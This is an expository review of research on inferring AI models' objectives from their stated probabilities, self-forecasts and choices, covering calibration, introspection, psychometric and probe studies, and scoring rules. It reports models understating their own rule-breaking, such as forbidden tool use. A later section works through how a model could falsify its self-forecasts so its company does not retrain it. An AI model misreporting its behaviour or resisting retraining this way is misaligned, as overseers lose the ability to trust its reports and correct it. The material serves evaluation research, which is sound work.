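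Including the number in the prompt may have changed how the model weighed mistakes against deferral. Or the model may not have been using its stated probability before, in which case the costs inferred from its original decisions were wrong. The wording of the question may also have contributed. It asked whether the model could decide if the patient was "likely" to have the condition, and it is easier to say yes when the prompt gives the probability.

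The change in apparent costs also made the researchers' predictions inaccurate. They calculated how much the reference probabilities should reduce the cost of wrong diagnoses and deferrals if the model's own weights stayed the same. The predicted reductions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual ones. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used the weights inferred after the change, but they had inferred those weights from the same decisions they were trying to predict.

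Telling a model the penalty for each mistake can also change the beliefs it states. When the researchers listed the penalties before asking for a probability, the answers typically differed from those to the usual question by 0.22 for Llama and 0.16 for DeepSeek. Repeating the usual question changed the answers by only 0.10 and 0.09. The chance that a patient is ill does not depend on the penalty for a mistake, so an agent with settled beliefs would have given the same answers with or without the penalties.

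The researchers also instructed the models to use particular costs. The inferred ratios usually moved towards the instructed ones, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to come close to the instructed ratio.

### Checking that the stated belief guides the decision

If Dr Moss believes that a patient's risk is 50 per cent but reports 20 per cent, an observer will wrongly infer that Moss weights missed cases four times as heavily as false alarms. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the stated probabilities matter little. Noise that shifted them by about 10 per cent on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. A consistent bias like Moss's doesn't average out as random errors do.

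Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated beliefs themselves in an earlier study of the same four tasks and models, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They reasoned that a stated probability should include everything the model knows about the patient's condition that affects its decision. If a model gives a group of patients the same 30 per cent risk, and those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it doesn't, the model used information that it left out of its estimate.

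This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 to 6 per cent for the other models. Adjusting the probabilities to match actual rates of illness didn't solve the problem, because the missing information was about differences between patients with the same stated risk.

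A second test checked whether decisions shifted consistently towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated risk rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six results were compatible with either a steady shift or no change at some levels of risk, and only Llama on fever clearly failed. The stated probabilities therefore seem related to the models' decisions, though they are incomplete.

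The researchers prove that a model that passes both tests behaves like some roughly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. They don't need to know what the agent values, but they must assume that the value it places on each action depends only on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise an agent could value whatever action it takes for each patient, and its beliefs would be irrelevant. A sophisticated enough agent could also pass both tests while misreporting its beliefs.

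### One degree of belief and sixteen answers

An observer can ask an agent many questions whose answers should all depend on the same belief, rather than relying on one stated probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) did this with nine models and 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

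Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions under stated rules, using three wordings for each of four break-even probabilities. For a break-even point of 20 per cent, the wordings were:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.

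- Accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not.

- Decide whether to screen, given that a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm.

An agent that minimises expected loss should give the same answer to all three. The bets also avoid the problem with bets on the model's own actions, because nothing the model does affects whether the patient is ill.

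Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief about each case. The log-odds of answering yes to decision question j are then

αⱼ + βⱼ ln(z/(1 − z)),

where αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case and βⱼ is positive. The researchers estimated these constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

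For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models and generally improved with capability. A version with two hidden numbers per case predicted no better than the version with one. For the best models, using the stated probability alone improved on guessing by more than 90 per cent as much as using all the other answers together.

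The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also changed its decisions at close to the instructed probabilities, whichever wording the researchers used. Weaker models often had to be more confident to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another wording. Someone who saw only the bets might have overestimated how much those models disliked false alarms.

Comparing instructed and actual break-even points can expose a consistent bias in stated beliefs. If Dr Moss is told to treat at a risk of 50 per cent but starts treating at a reported risk of 20 per cent, the reports are probably too low. This check works only if the agent follows the instruction and doesn't adjust its decisions to fit its reports.

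These results are good evidence that capable models act as though they have a fairly stable degree of belief about each case. They provide less evidence about preferences, because all of the 13 decisions except the plain one came with the relevant rule or payoffs. In the plain decision, if a model starts to recommend screening when it thinks the risk is 10 per cent, its choices imply that it treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offers more direct evidence of consistent preferences. It reports that a single utility ranking for each of seven models, in each of four subjects, predicted new choices between outcomes with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. Those choices didn't require the models to combine a belief about an uncertain event with a preference about its consequences.

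Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers. They call z a belief because it predicts behaviour, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

### Beliefs that differ from run to run

A model that reasons about the same case more than once may also reach different beliefs about it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

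Such differences can look like noise in the choice. Suppose Dr Lee concludes that a patient's risk is 10 per cent on half the occasions and 30 per cent on the others, and always takes whichever action is better given that estimate. Lee then treats the patient half the time. An observer who knew only the average belief, 20 per cent, would think Lee was indifferent, although Lee has a clear preference on every occasion.

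With a language model, the observer can copy the same reasoning into two conversations, then ask for the belief in one and the decision in the other. Smolin and Wilder found that answers generally predicted each other better when they came after the same reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Actions that fit neither beliefs nor values

An observer who knows an agent's beliefs can still misread its values if the agent fails to act on those beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's position and progress from its internal activity, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state.

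They used these to calculate how much value each action lost compared with the best action under the model's apparent beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards. The classifiers' estimates of its state became less certain over the same period, so more precise beliefs don't seem to explain the improvement.

The size of the loss depends on the estimated values, which correctly predicted only 29 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards. Guessing among the four directions would get 25 per cent right. Some of the apparent failure to act on beliefs may therefore come from errors in these estimates, and Okcu and colleagues say that their measures do not identify the cause of each failure.

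They also describe three cases that don't depend on those estimates. The model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then chose to walk into it, which left it where it was. An observer who assumed the model always acted on its beliefs would have to conclude it preferred to stay put.

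## Forecasts that are honest but inaccurate

An honest agent may still misjudge how often it would take an action. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur, so a calibrated agent takes about 30 per cent of the actions to which it assigns a 30 per cent probability. How much poor calibration distorts the inferred objective depends on both the size and the pattern of the errors.

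### From wrong forecasts to wrong values

The agent in the first example gave an hour a weight of 0.4 and a dollar a weight of 0.03. Its log-odds in the two scenarios were 1.4 and 0.5, or probabilities of 80 and 62 per cent. Suppose it exaggerates by doubling its log-odds and forecasts 94 and 73 per cent. The observer then calculates weights of 0.8 and 0.06. Both are twice the true value, but an hour still appears to be worth about 13 dollars. As with a misjudged noise scale, the ratios between differences in value stay the same.

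Adding the same number to all the log-odds does change those ratios. If the agent overstates its log-odds of choosing X by 0.5 in both scenarios, the observer calculates a weight of 0.65 for an hour and 0.03 for a dollar, so an hour seems worth about 22 dollars. X saved two extra hours in both scenarios, so the observer can't tell how much of the weight on time comes from the agent's preferences and how much comes from its habit of overstating the log-odds of X. A scenario with two identical options would reveal the habit, because the log-odds should be zero.

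Errors that depend on what a scenario is about are harder to detect. Suppose an agent hides a fault from a customer in 20 per cent of the cases where it could, but forecasts 5 per cent. The true log-odds are −1.39 and the forecast gives −2.94, so the observer overstates the agent's aversion to hiding the fault by 1.56λ. If λ = 1 and the agent's forecasts about money are accurate, the observer will conclude that the agent would need 98 dollars to become as likely to hide the fault as to report it, when 46 would be enough. The equations would still be consistent, as with any steady distortion.

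Random errors do less damage, but they don't cancel perfectly. If an act's true probability is 10 per cent and the agent forecasts 5 per cent half the time and 15 per cent the other half, the average log-odds of its forecasts are −2.34 instead of −2.20.

Rounding to whole percentages hardly matters for common acts, but it is severe for rare ones.

| Stated forecast | True probabilities that round to it | Range of log-odds they cover |
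|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% to 50.5% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 9.5% to 10.5% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1.11 |
| 0% | Below 0.5% | Unlimited |

An act with a true probability of one in a thousand is worth 6.9λ less than its only alternative. If the agent rounds the probability up to 1 per cent, the observer infers a gap of 4.6λ, and if the agent rounds it down to 0, the inferred gap is infinite. The observer can replace 0 with some small number, as economists did in the electricity study, but then that arbitrary number determines the inferred gap. This is a serious weakness because observers most need forecasts for rare acts, which take too many runs to count. Asking the agent to give the chance as "one in how many thousand" would avoid the rounding, but it helps only if the agent can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand.

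### Models trained to forecast their own replies

Much of the research on whether language models can forecast their own behaviour follows an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict, without reasoning first, a property of its reply, such as the second character or whether the reply would favour the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then gave the model the same prompt in a separate conversation and compared its reply with the prediction.

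At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On tasks outside this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

To find out whether a model used anything beyond those examples, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, although generally more capable, predicted Llama's with only 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4 per cent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that these models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage was less than one percentage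 point for the older GPT-3.5.

The training also improved calibration. Binder and colleagues trained each model only on its most likely reply, which doesn't show how likely the alternatives are. They then sampled forecasts and actual replies 20 times per prompt and compared the frequencies. In a task about continuing a list of animals, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. When a model trained on Llama's record made the forecasts, the average error was 21.3. Llama's gains were smaller for other properties. Because the researchers counted forecasts, the models never had to name a percentage. An observer could use the same technique to avoid rounding, but would need far more than 20 samples for rare acts.

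Binder and colleagues suspect that a model makes such forecasts by simulation, beginning to compute its reply and then working out the property of that reply. The models failed to predict properties that seem to require simulating a longer text, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that simulation would explain the results without a separate ability to inspect internal states. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), another group found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that they predict themselves no better than this similarity would suggest.

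If models forecast their actions by simulating them, they should do best on short, immediate replies. A decision that follows several paragraphs of reasoning would be much harder for them to forecast. An observer who wants accurate forecasts doesn't need to settle whether simulation counts as introspection.

### Two studies that disagree

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found privileged access without any fine-tuning. One of its four tasks used ethical dilemmas with two options. A model reasoned step by step, then stated how likely it was to take each option, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over ten runs. In separate runs, the model had to predict, without reasoning, the probabilities it would state. The other tasks were predicting a particular word of a reply, recognising which prompt had produced a text, and writing clues to help a fresh copy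 of the model guess a word.

Overall, the models did better at these tasks than other models did when the behaviour was their own (p = 0.021). In the dilemmas, GPT 5.2's forecasts were also closer to its considered probabilities than its immediate answers were, so it seems able to anticipate some of the effect of reasoning.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used nine tests of behaviour, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points and breaking an airline's rules while serving its customers. They tested six small or medium-sized models once each and three leading models both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries. In one test, a user disputes the model's correct answer to an exam question, and they recorded how often the model gave way in each academic subject. They then asked the model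 to forecast such rates, for example by asking "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you…". The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the measured rates, averaged over models and tests.

| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, given its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
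| Another model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The low correlations show that the models were poor at predicting in which situations they would misbehave more. A general tendency to guess too high or too low wouldn't explain them, because a fixed shift or rescaling of the forecasts doesn't change the correlation.

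When asked about AI agents in general, models do not seem to be predicting themselves. If they were, their answers should fit their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour. But even when Blandfort and Pawar asked each model about itself and showed it the exact items, its answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. The leading models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

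The forecasts also understated harmful behaviour. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given a description put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for a generic AI agent. They rated themselves higher than a generic agent on how often they would answer exam questions correctly. In a test of whether they would use a forbidden tool under pressure, they almost always forecast 0 per cent, which was 42 points too low on average. An observer who took those answers literally would infer that the models had an unlimited aversion to something they did quite often. The models may have been mistaken or unwilling to admit the behaviour, and the experiments can't fully distinguish the two.

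The wording of the question seems to contribute. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49 per cent of answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar noticed that models often treated "would you" as a request for a policy and replied "I would not", whereas they answered the general question by estimating a frequency. Explaining what the test counted as misbehaviour made the denials stronger. When the question described cheating as picking the wrong answer for points, the average forecast of one Gemini model fell from 75 per cent to 0.

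### Why the designs give different answers

The two studies chose different kinds of cases. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three AI judges disagreed most. Knowing how AI models usually answer helps little on such cases, so any self-knowledge has more chance to show. Blandfort and Pawar used public tests, and the models behave much alike on some of these. They estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in exam accuracy across subjects was specific to a model, but that the figure for breaking the airline's rules was about 97 per cent. Self-knowledge could therefore have helped a lot in predicting rule-breaking, yet forecasts based on the exact opening of each conversation had a correlation of only 0.11. Part of the difficulty may have been predicting how a long conversation would develop.

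In the dilemmas, the models also forecast a probability they would later state, rather than an action they would take. An agent whose statements about itself were consistent but wrong could do very well on that task.

Binder and colleagues asked about single replies, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. To test whether this difference matters, they gave four models the same kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its forecast and measured rates of behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same contrast, so both sets of findings can be correct. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model computes its next reply while reading the prompt, so training can teach it to report that information, but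 that it doesn't compute its rate across many situations at any one moment.

Inferring an objective from counterfactual scenarios requires the probability of a particular action in a fully described situation. In the closest test, models saw the exact items and gave a forecast for each. On the four tests that used only short text exchanges, the correlations between forecasts and measured rates were between 0.26 and 0.43. Even the highest accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the measured rates.

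Other evidence is also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own behaviour helps others predict that behaviour more than an explanation from a different, even stronger, model does. An explanation in words may therefore contain information that a model fails to express as a percentage.

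### Questionnaires about general tendencies

An observer could ask an agent about its habits instead of describing particular scenarios. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about tendencies that matter for AI models, such as refusing harmless requests, and put each question to 25 models 30 times. The models' answers were very consistent between runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

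The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, though that figure is imprecise with only 25 models. Ratings by people and by AI judges correlated at 0.51, so there were real differences between the models to detect. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

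This design tests whether models can identify how they differ from one another. A model could correctly predict its own actions in every scenario and still be unable to judge whether other models are more cautious. The result is a reason not to treat consistent answers as accurate, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts of specific acts.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for particular tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.67 in a test of honesty, 0.47 in one of sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) and 0.22 in a card game about risk. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing about behaviour. When the task was in a separate conversation, the correlation for honesty remained, but the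 one for sycophancy collapsed.

A model that can see its earlier answers may act in line with them. Kocielnik and colleagues found that asking a model to evaluate a policy often led it to adopt that policy. Evaluators should therefore ask for forecasts and choices in separate conversations.

A model's forecasts may be accurate despite the low correlations across conversations. Each correlation compares about 54 runs of one model under slightly different settings. If the model's behaviour doesn't differ reliably between those settings, the model could forecast its average rate perfectly and still get a correlation of zero. In the sycophancy task, differences in behaviour between settings did not reappear in a second conversation.

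### Overconfidence about success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 programming tasks and asked them, before each attempt, how likely they were to succeed. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid 1 dollar for success and cost 1 dollar for failure. They chose tasks that the model had an even chance of being able to solve. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so many models accepted too many contracts. An observer who knew the true success rates and assumed that the models did too would have mistaken this overconfidence for a taste for risk.

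Some models learned from their results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, although its stated confidence had fallen much less. GPT 4.1 hardly changed. In longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went along.

### Reading internal activity instead of asking

An observer with access to a model's internals can try to predict its behaviour without asking it anything. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* describes probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. Before the model wrote any tokens, the probes could predict features of the whole reply, including whether the model would follow its instructions and whether an attempt to bypass its safety training would succeed. They could also sometimes predict the answer the model would reach after reasoning. In text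 classification tasks, using these predictions to skip the reasoning reduced computation by 65 per cent on average, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A probe has no bias in the model's favour, and its creators can put a mathematical bound on its errors. But it needs training examples of the behaviour in question. Like most such guarantees, the bound also depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set it. The probes did work on some new datasets, which is encouraging for an observer who wants to predict the model's choices in scenarios it has never faced.

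More general tools for reading internal activity have done less well. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or as a list of active concepts. They gave the output to a second model, which had to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the first model's behaviour. The second model predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the altered detail and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. This is consistent with the results with probes, because a probe learns from examples which internal activity precedes a particular behaviour, while these tools leave the reader to guess that connection.

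### Correcting forecasts against measured behaviour

An observer can measure an agent's behaviour in some scenarios, compare it with the agent's forecasts, and use the errors to correct its forecasts for other scenarios. Suppose an agent forecasts a 5 per cent chance of hiding one fault from a customer but actually hides it 20 per cent of the time. The log-odds of the forecast are too low by 1.56, so the observer adds that amount to the log-odds of the other forecasts. If the agent forecasts a 10 per cent chance of hiding a different fault, the corrected probability is about 35 per cent.

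This is right only if the agent makes the same error about both faults. If its 10 per cent forecast of delivering an order late was already accurate, the correction would create an error as large as the one it was meant to remove. Whatever causes the error must therefore be similar in the measured and unmeasured scenarios. For the Claude Sonnet models, a correction for overconfidence learned at the start of a programming task would be too small by the end.

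It can be hard to judge which scenarios are alike. Karvonen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a short program to explain, and the model made a particular mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed two of the program's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The renaming didn't change what the program did, but the log-odds of the mistake fell by about 5.2. A correction based on the first version could be useless for the second.

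Blandfort and Pawar tried a limited correction. They used some groups of situations to learn whether a model's forecasts ran in the right direction or the reverse, put the forecasts on a common scale, and applied the result to groups they had held out. This usually made the forecasts slightly worse. The average correlation fell from 0.08 to 0.04 for forecasts based on a description and from 0.22 to 0.17 for those based on the exact items. The correction helped mainly with forecasts of giving way to a user's objections, because some models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave way most. When models chose which of two situations was more likely to make them give way, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.35.

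That experiment only tested whether correction improves the ranking of situations. An observer might still use measured rates to remove some of the average understatement. But if an agent answers 0 per cent every time, as the models did about the forbidden tool, a correction can only replace every answer with the same number.

Rare acts are a problem here too, because the observer would have to measure some of them, at thousands of runs each, to learn how the agent's forecasts for them err. The observer could use fewer runs by learning the correction from common acts and assuming that it also holds for rare ones.

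Asking a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, removes much of the bias without any measurement. When models saw the exact items, their forecasts were 9 percentage points too low on average for themselves and 2 points too low for AI agents in general. But an objective inferred from the general forecasts would be that of a typical AI agent, rather than the specific agent the observer wanted to know about.

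### Training a model on its own record

An observer could also use the measured behaviour to train the model to forecast better. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to forecast their own tendency to say yes, measured as how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The training examples showed the model several questions and asked how many out of 100 like them it would answer with "yes". The table shows correlations for 40 categories of question left out of the training. The last column gives the average change in the measured tendency, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

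| Model | Old forecasts, old behaviour | New forecasts, new behaviour | New forecasts, old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became much better at forecasting this tendency, but the training also changed the tendency. A model uses the same parameters to describe its behaviour and to produce it, so training the descriptions can change the behaviour. After training, Qwen's forecasts described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The observer could measure the new behaviour, train the original model on that record instead, and repeat until the record and the behaviour match. Gemma's record and behaviour nearly matched after one round. The resulting model could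 describe itself, but it would no longer be the model the observer set out to understand.

Accuracy can also improve because training has made the model easier to predict. After training, the correlation between Llama's forecasts of its own demographic bias and its actual bias was 0.22 higher. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, so more than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may have come from Llama becoming more typical.

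The improvements were narrow, too. Training on rates of saying yes didn't consistently improve results on the other tests, and the models' forecasts for exact items mostly didn't improve. Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to answer a simpler question, whether a given change to a prompt would alter their behaviour. Those models improved on new behaviours and on prompts from a different source. An observer could use such answers to decide which details a scenario has to include, although a yes or no doesn't give the probability of an action.

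The observer can avoid changing the model under study by training a copy to forecast the original's behaviour. It then doesn't matter if training changes how the copy itself behaves, because its forecasts are compared with the original's behaviour. The relevant correlations, between forecasts after training and behaviour before it, range from 0.71 to 0.95 on new categories of the same kind of question. For a different kind of choice, the observer would have to measure the original's behaviour again and train the copy further.

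## Forecasts shaped by the agent's interests

An agent that knows exactly how it would behave may still have a reason to report something else. A company might use a model's answers to decide whether to retrain it or how much authority to give it, and the model may care about that decision. Models can understate their own bad behaviour without such a motive, but an agent with one can choose its false answers and make them consistent with one another.

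### Answers that any agent could give

Suppose a company asks a model how likely it would be to hide a fault from a customer, in thousands of scenarios that differ in how much profit hiding it would bring. The model's true log-odds of hiding the fault are 0.03 times the profit in dollars, minus 1.39, so it is equally likely to hide or report the fault when the profit is about 46 dollars. The company will retrain any model whose answers put this figure below 200 dollars. The model can avoid retraining just by using 6 instead of 1.39 when it calculates its answers, which raises the figure to 200 dollars.

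| Profit from hiding the fault | True probability of hiding it | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 100 dollars | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 200 dollars | 0.99 | 0.50 |

An honest model with a stronger aversion to hiding faults would give these same answers. Adding more scenarios would not expose the model, because it can calculate the honest model's answer to each one in the same way.

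Under any method of interpreting answers, some complete set of answers leads to the conclusion the agent likes best. If no answer carries a penalty, every agent that wants this conclusion can give those answers, whatever its objective. The observer then receives identical answers from agents with different objectives and cannot tell which objective an agent has, no matter how many answers it collects.

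This requires several assumptions. Agents with different objectives must want the observer to reach the same conclusion, and must care about that more than about telling the truth. Answering falsely must itself be no worse for the agent than answering truthfully, and the observer must have nothing to check the answers against. The agent must also be able to work out what an agent with another objective would say. This last assumption is less demanding than it may seem. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies an algorithm that learns how to act towards an agent by asking about its payoffs or its best responses. The paper shows that the agent can always compute false payoffs that lead the algorithm to a choice that is optimal or nearly optimal for the agent.

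### Honesty and the cost of pretending

The argument fails if training has given a model a disposition, even an imperfect one, to answer truthfully regardless of its objective. Suppose one in five models has an objective that the company would reject. If all of these models give the answers an acceptable model would give, a favourable set of answers leaves the chance of a bad objective at 20 per cent. If nine in ten of them answer honestly instead, a favourable set reduces the chance to 2.4 per cent. But the reduction depends on how honest models are when the truth would reveal a bad objective, and a company can't learn that from their answers to harmless questions.

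Training can also make a model's statements about itself less truthful. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that training a model to say it has no preferences, when it consistently chooses some prompts over others, teaches it to misrepresent itself. The paper concludes that people should then trust the model's other reports about itself less.

Even a dishonest agent may tell the truth if the observer's response to a false answer would hurt it. An agent that values an hour at 13 dollars could claim to value it at 40, but it would regret this if the observer then charged it 30 dollars for every hour saved. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is one of two types, depending on current black-market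 prices, which the ranger doesn't know.

| Poacher | Successful attack on area 1 | Successful attack on area 2 | Caught in either area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Type B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger does best to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average payoff of 0. Against type B, the ranger should divide the time equally. A type A poacher who passes for type B therefore faces a ranger who patrols area 1 only half the time, and can attack there for an average payoff of 1.

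The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 just over half the time against anyone who seems to be type B. A type B poacher then attacks area 2. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would have to do the same, for an average payoff of about −1/3, and does better by behaving as type A. The change lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005 per encounter with type B. But the ranger needs a list of the possible types and their payoffs, and with many types it can be computationally intractable even to approximate the best policy. An observer trying to discover an unknown objective usually has no such list.

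### Paying for accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided it cannot affect the outcome. The Brier score is a common example. If f is the forecast probability of an action, and y is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

−(f − y)².

An agent that takes the action with probability p gets an average score of

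−(p − f)² − p(1 − p).

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe the two parts as bias and variance. The forecast affects only the bias, which is zero when f equals p. For example, if p is 0.62, an honest forecast scores −0.24 on average and a forecast of 0.90 scores −0.31.

The payment has to be worth more to the agent than whatever it would gain from a false conclusion. With the Brier score, this is hardest to achieve for rare acts. Reporting 0.1 per cent instead of a true 1 per cent changes the log-odds by 2.3 but reduces the average payment by only 0.00008. Reporting 60 per cent instead of a true 50 per cent changes the log-odds by only 0.4 but reduces the average payment by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster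 gave to the actual outcome. Its penalties for the two lies are closer, at 0.014 for the rare act and 0.020 for the other. An observer who wants to infer values from log-odds should therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

### When the forecaster controls the outcome

The variance p(1 − p) is a fixed loss only if the forecaster cannot change p, and an agent that forecasts its own action can change it. If it is free to choose, it takes the action it prefers, forecasts it at 100 per cent and collects the full payment. Its forecast then shows only which action it ranks higher, as betting rates do when an agent bets on its own action.

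An agent that keeps some randomness distorts the result in a less obvious way. Suppose A is worth 0.5 more than B, λ = 1, and the agent values one point of Brier score as much as one unit of anything else. Without a payment, it takes A with probability 0.62. Once it has forecast f, taking A costs it (1 − f)² and taking B costs it f², so the advantage of A becomes

0.5 − (1 − f)² + f² = 2f − 0.5.

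If the forecast is accurate, it must equal the softmax probability that follows from this advantage:

f = 1/(1 + exp(−(2f − 0.5))).

The only solution is about 0.72. The agent forecasts a 72 per cent chance of taking A and takes it 72 per cent of the time, so any check would confirm its honesty. But the log-odds are 0.94, so an observer who forgets about the payment will infer a gap in value nearly twice the true one.

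A smaller payment distorts the action less but also gives the agent less reason to be accurate. The last column of the table gives the average loss, in the same units as the gap, from a forecast that is 20 percentage points off.

| Value of one point of score | Probability of A | Inferred gap (true gap 0.5) | Loss from a 20-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.004 |
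| 1 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.04 | 0.08 |

An observer who knows how much the agent values the score can correct for its effect. If one point is worth w to the agent, the score adds w(2f − 1)/λ to the log-odds. In the example this is 0.44, and subtracting it from 0.94 gives the true gap of 0.5.

The correction assumes that the forecast is accurate, but whether it is depends on why the agent randomises. An agent that values variety or responds to circumstances hidden from the observer does best to forecast accurately. An agent whose randomness comes from misjudgements it would rather avoid does better to forecast a 100 per cent chance of A. The extreme forecast makes B so much worse for the agent that it chooses B less often, though it still takes A only 82 per cent of the time. The forecast then works as a commitment, and its log-odds are infinite.

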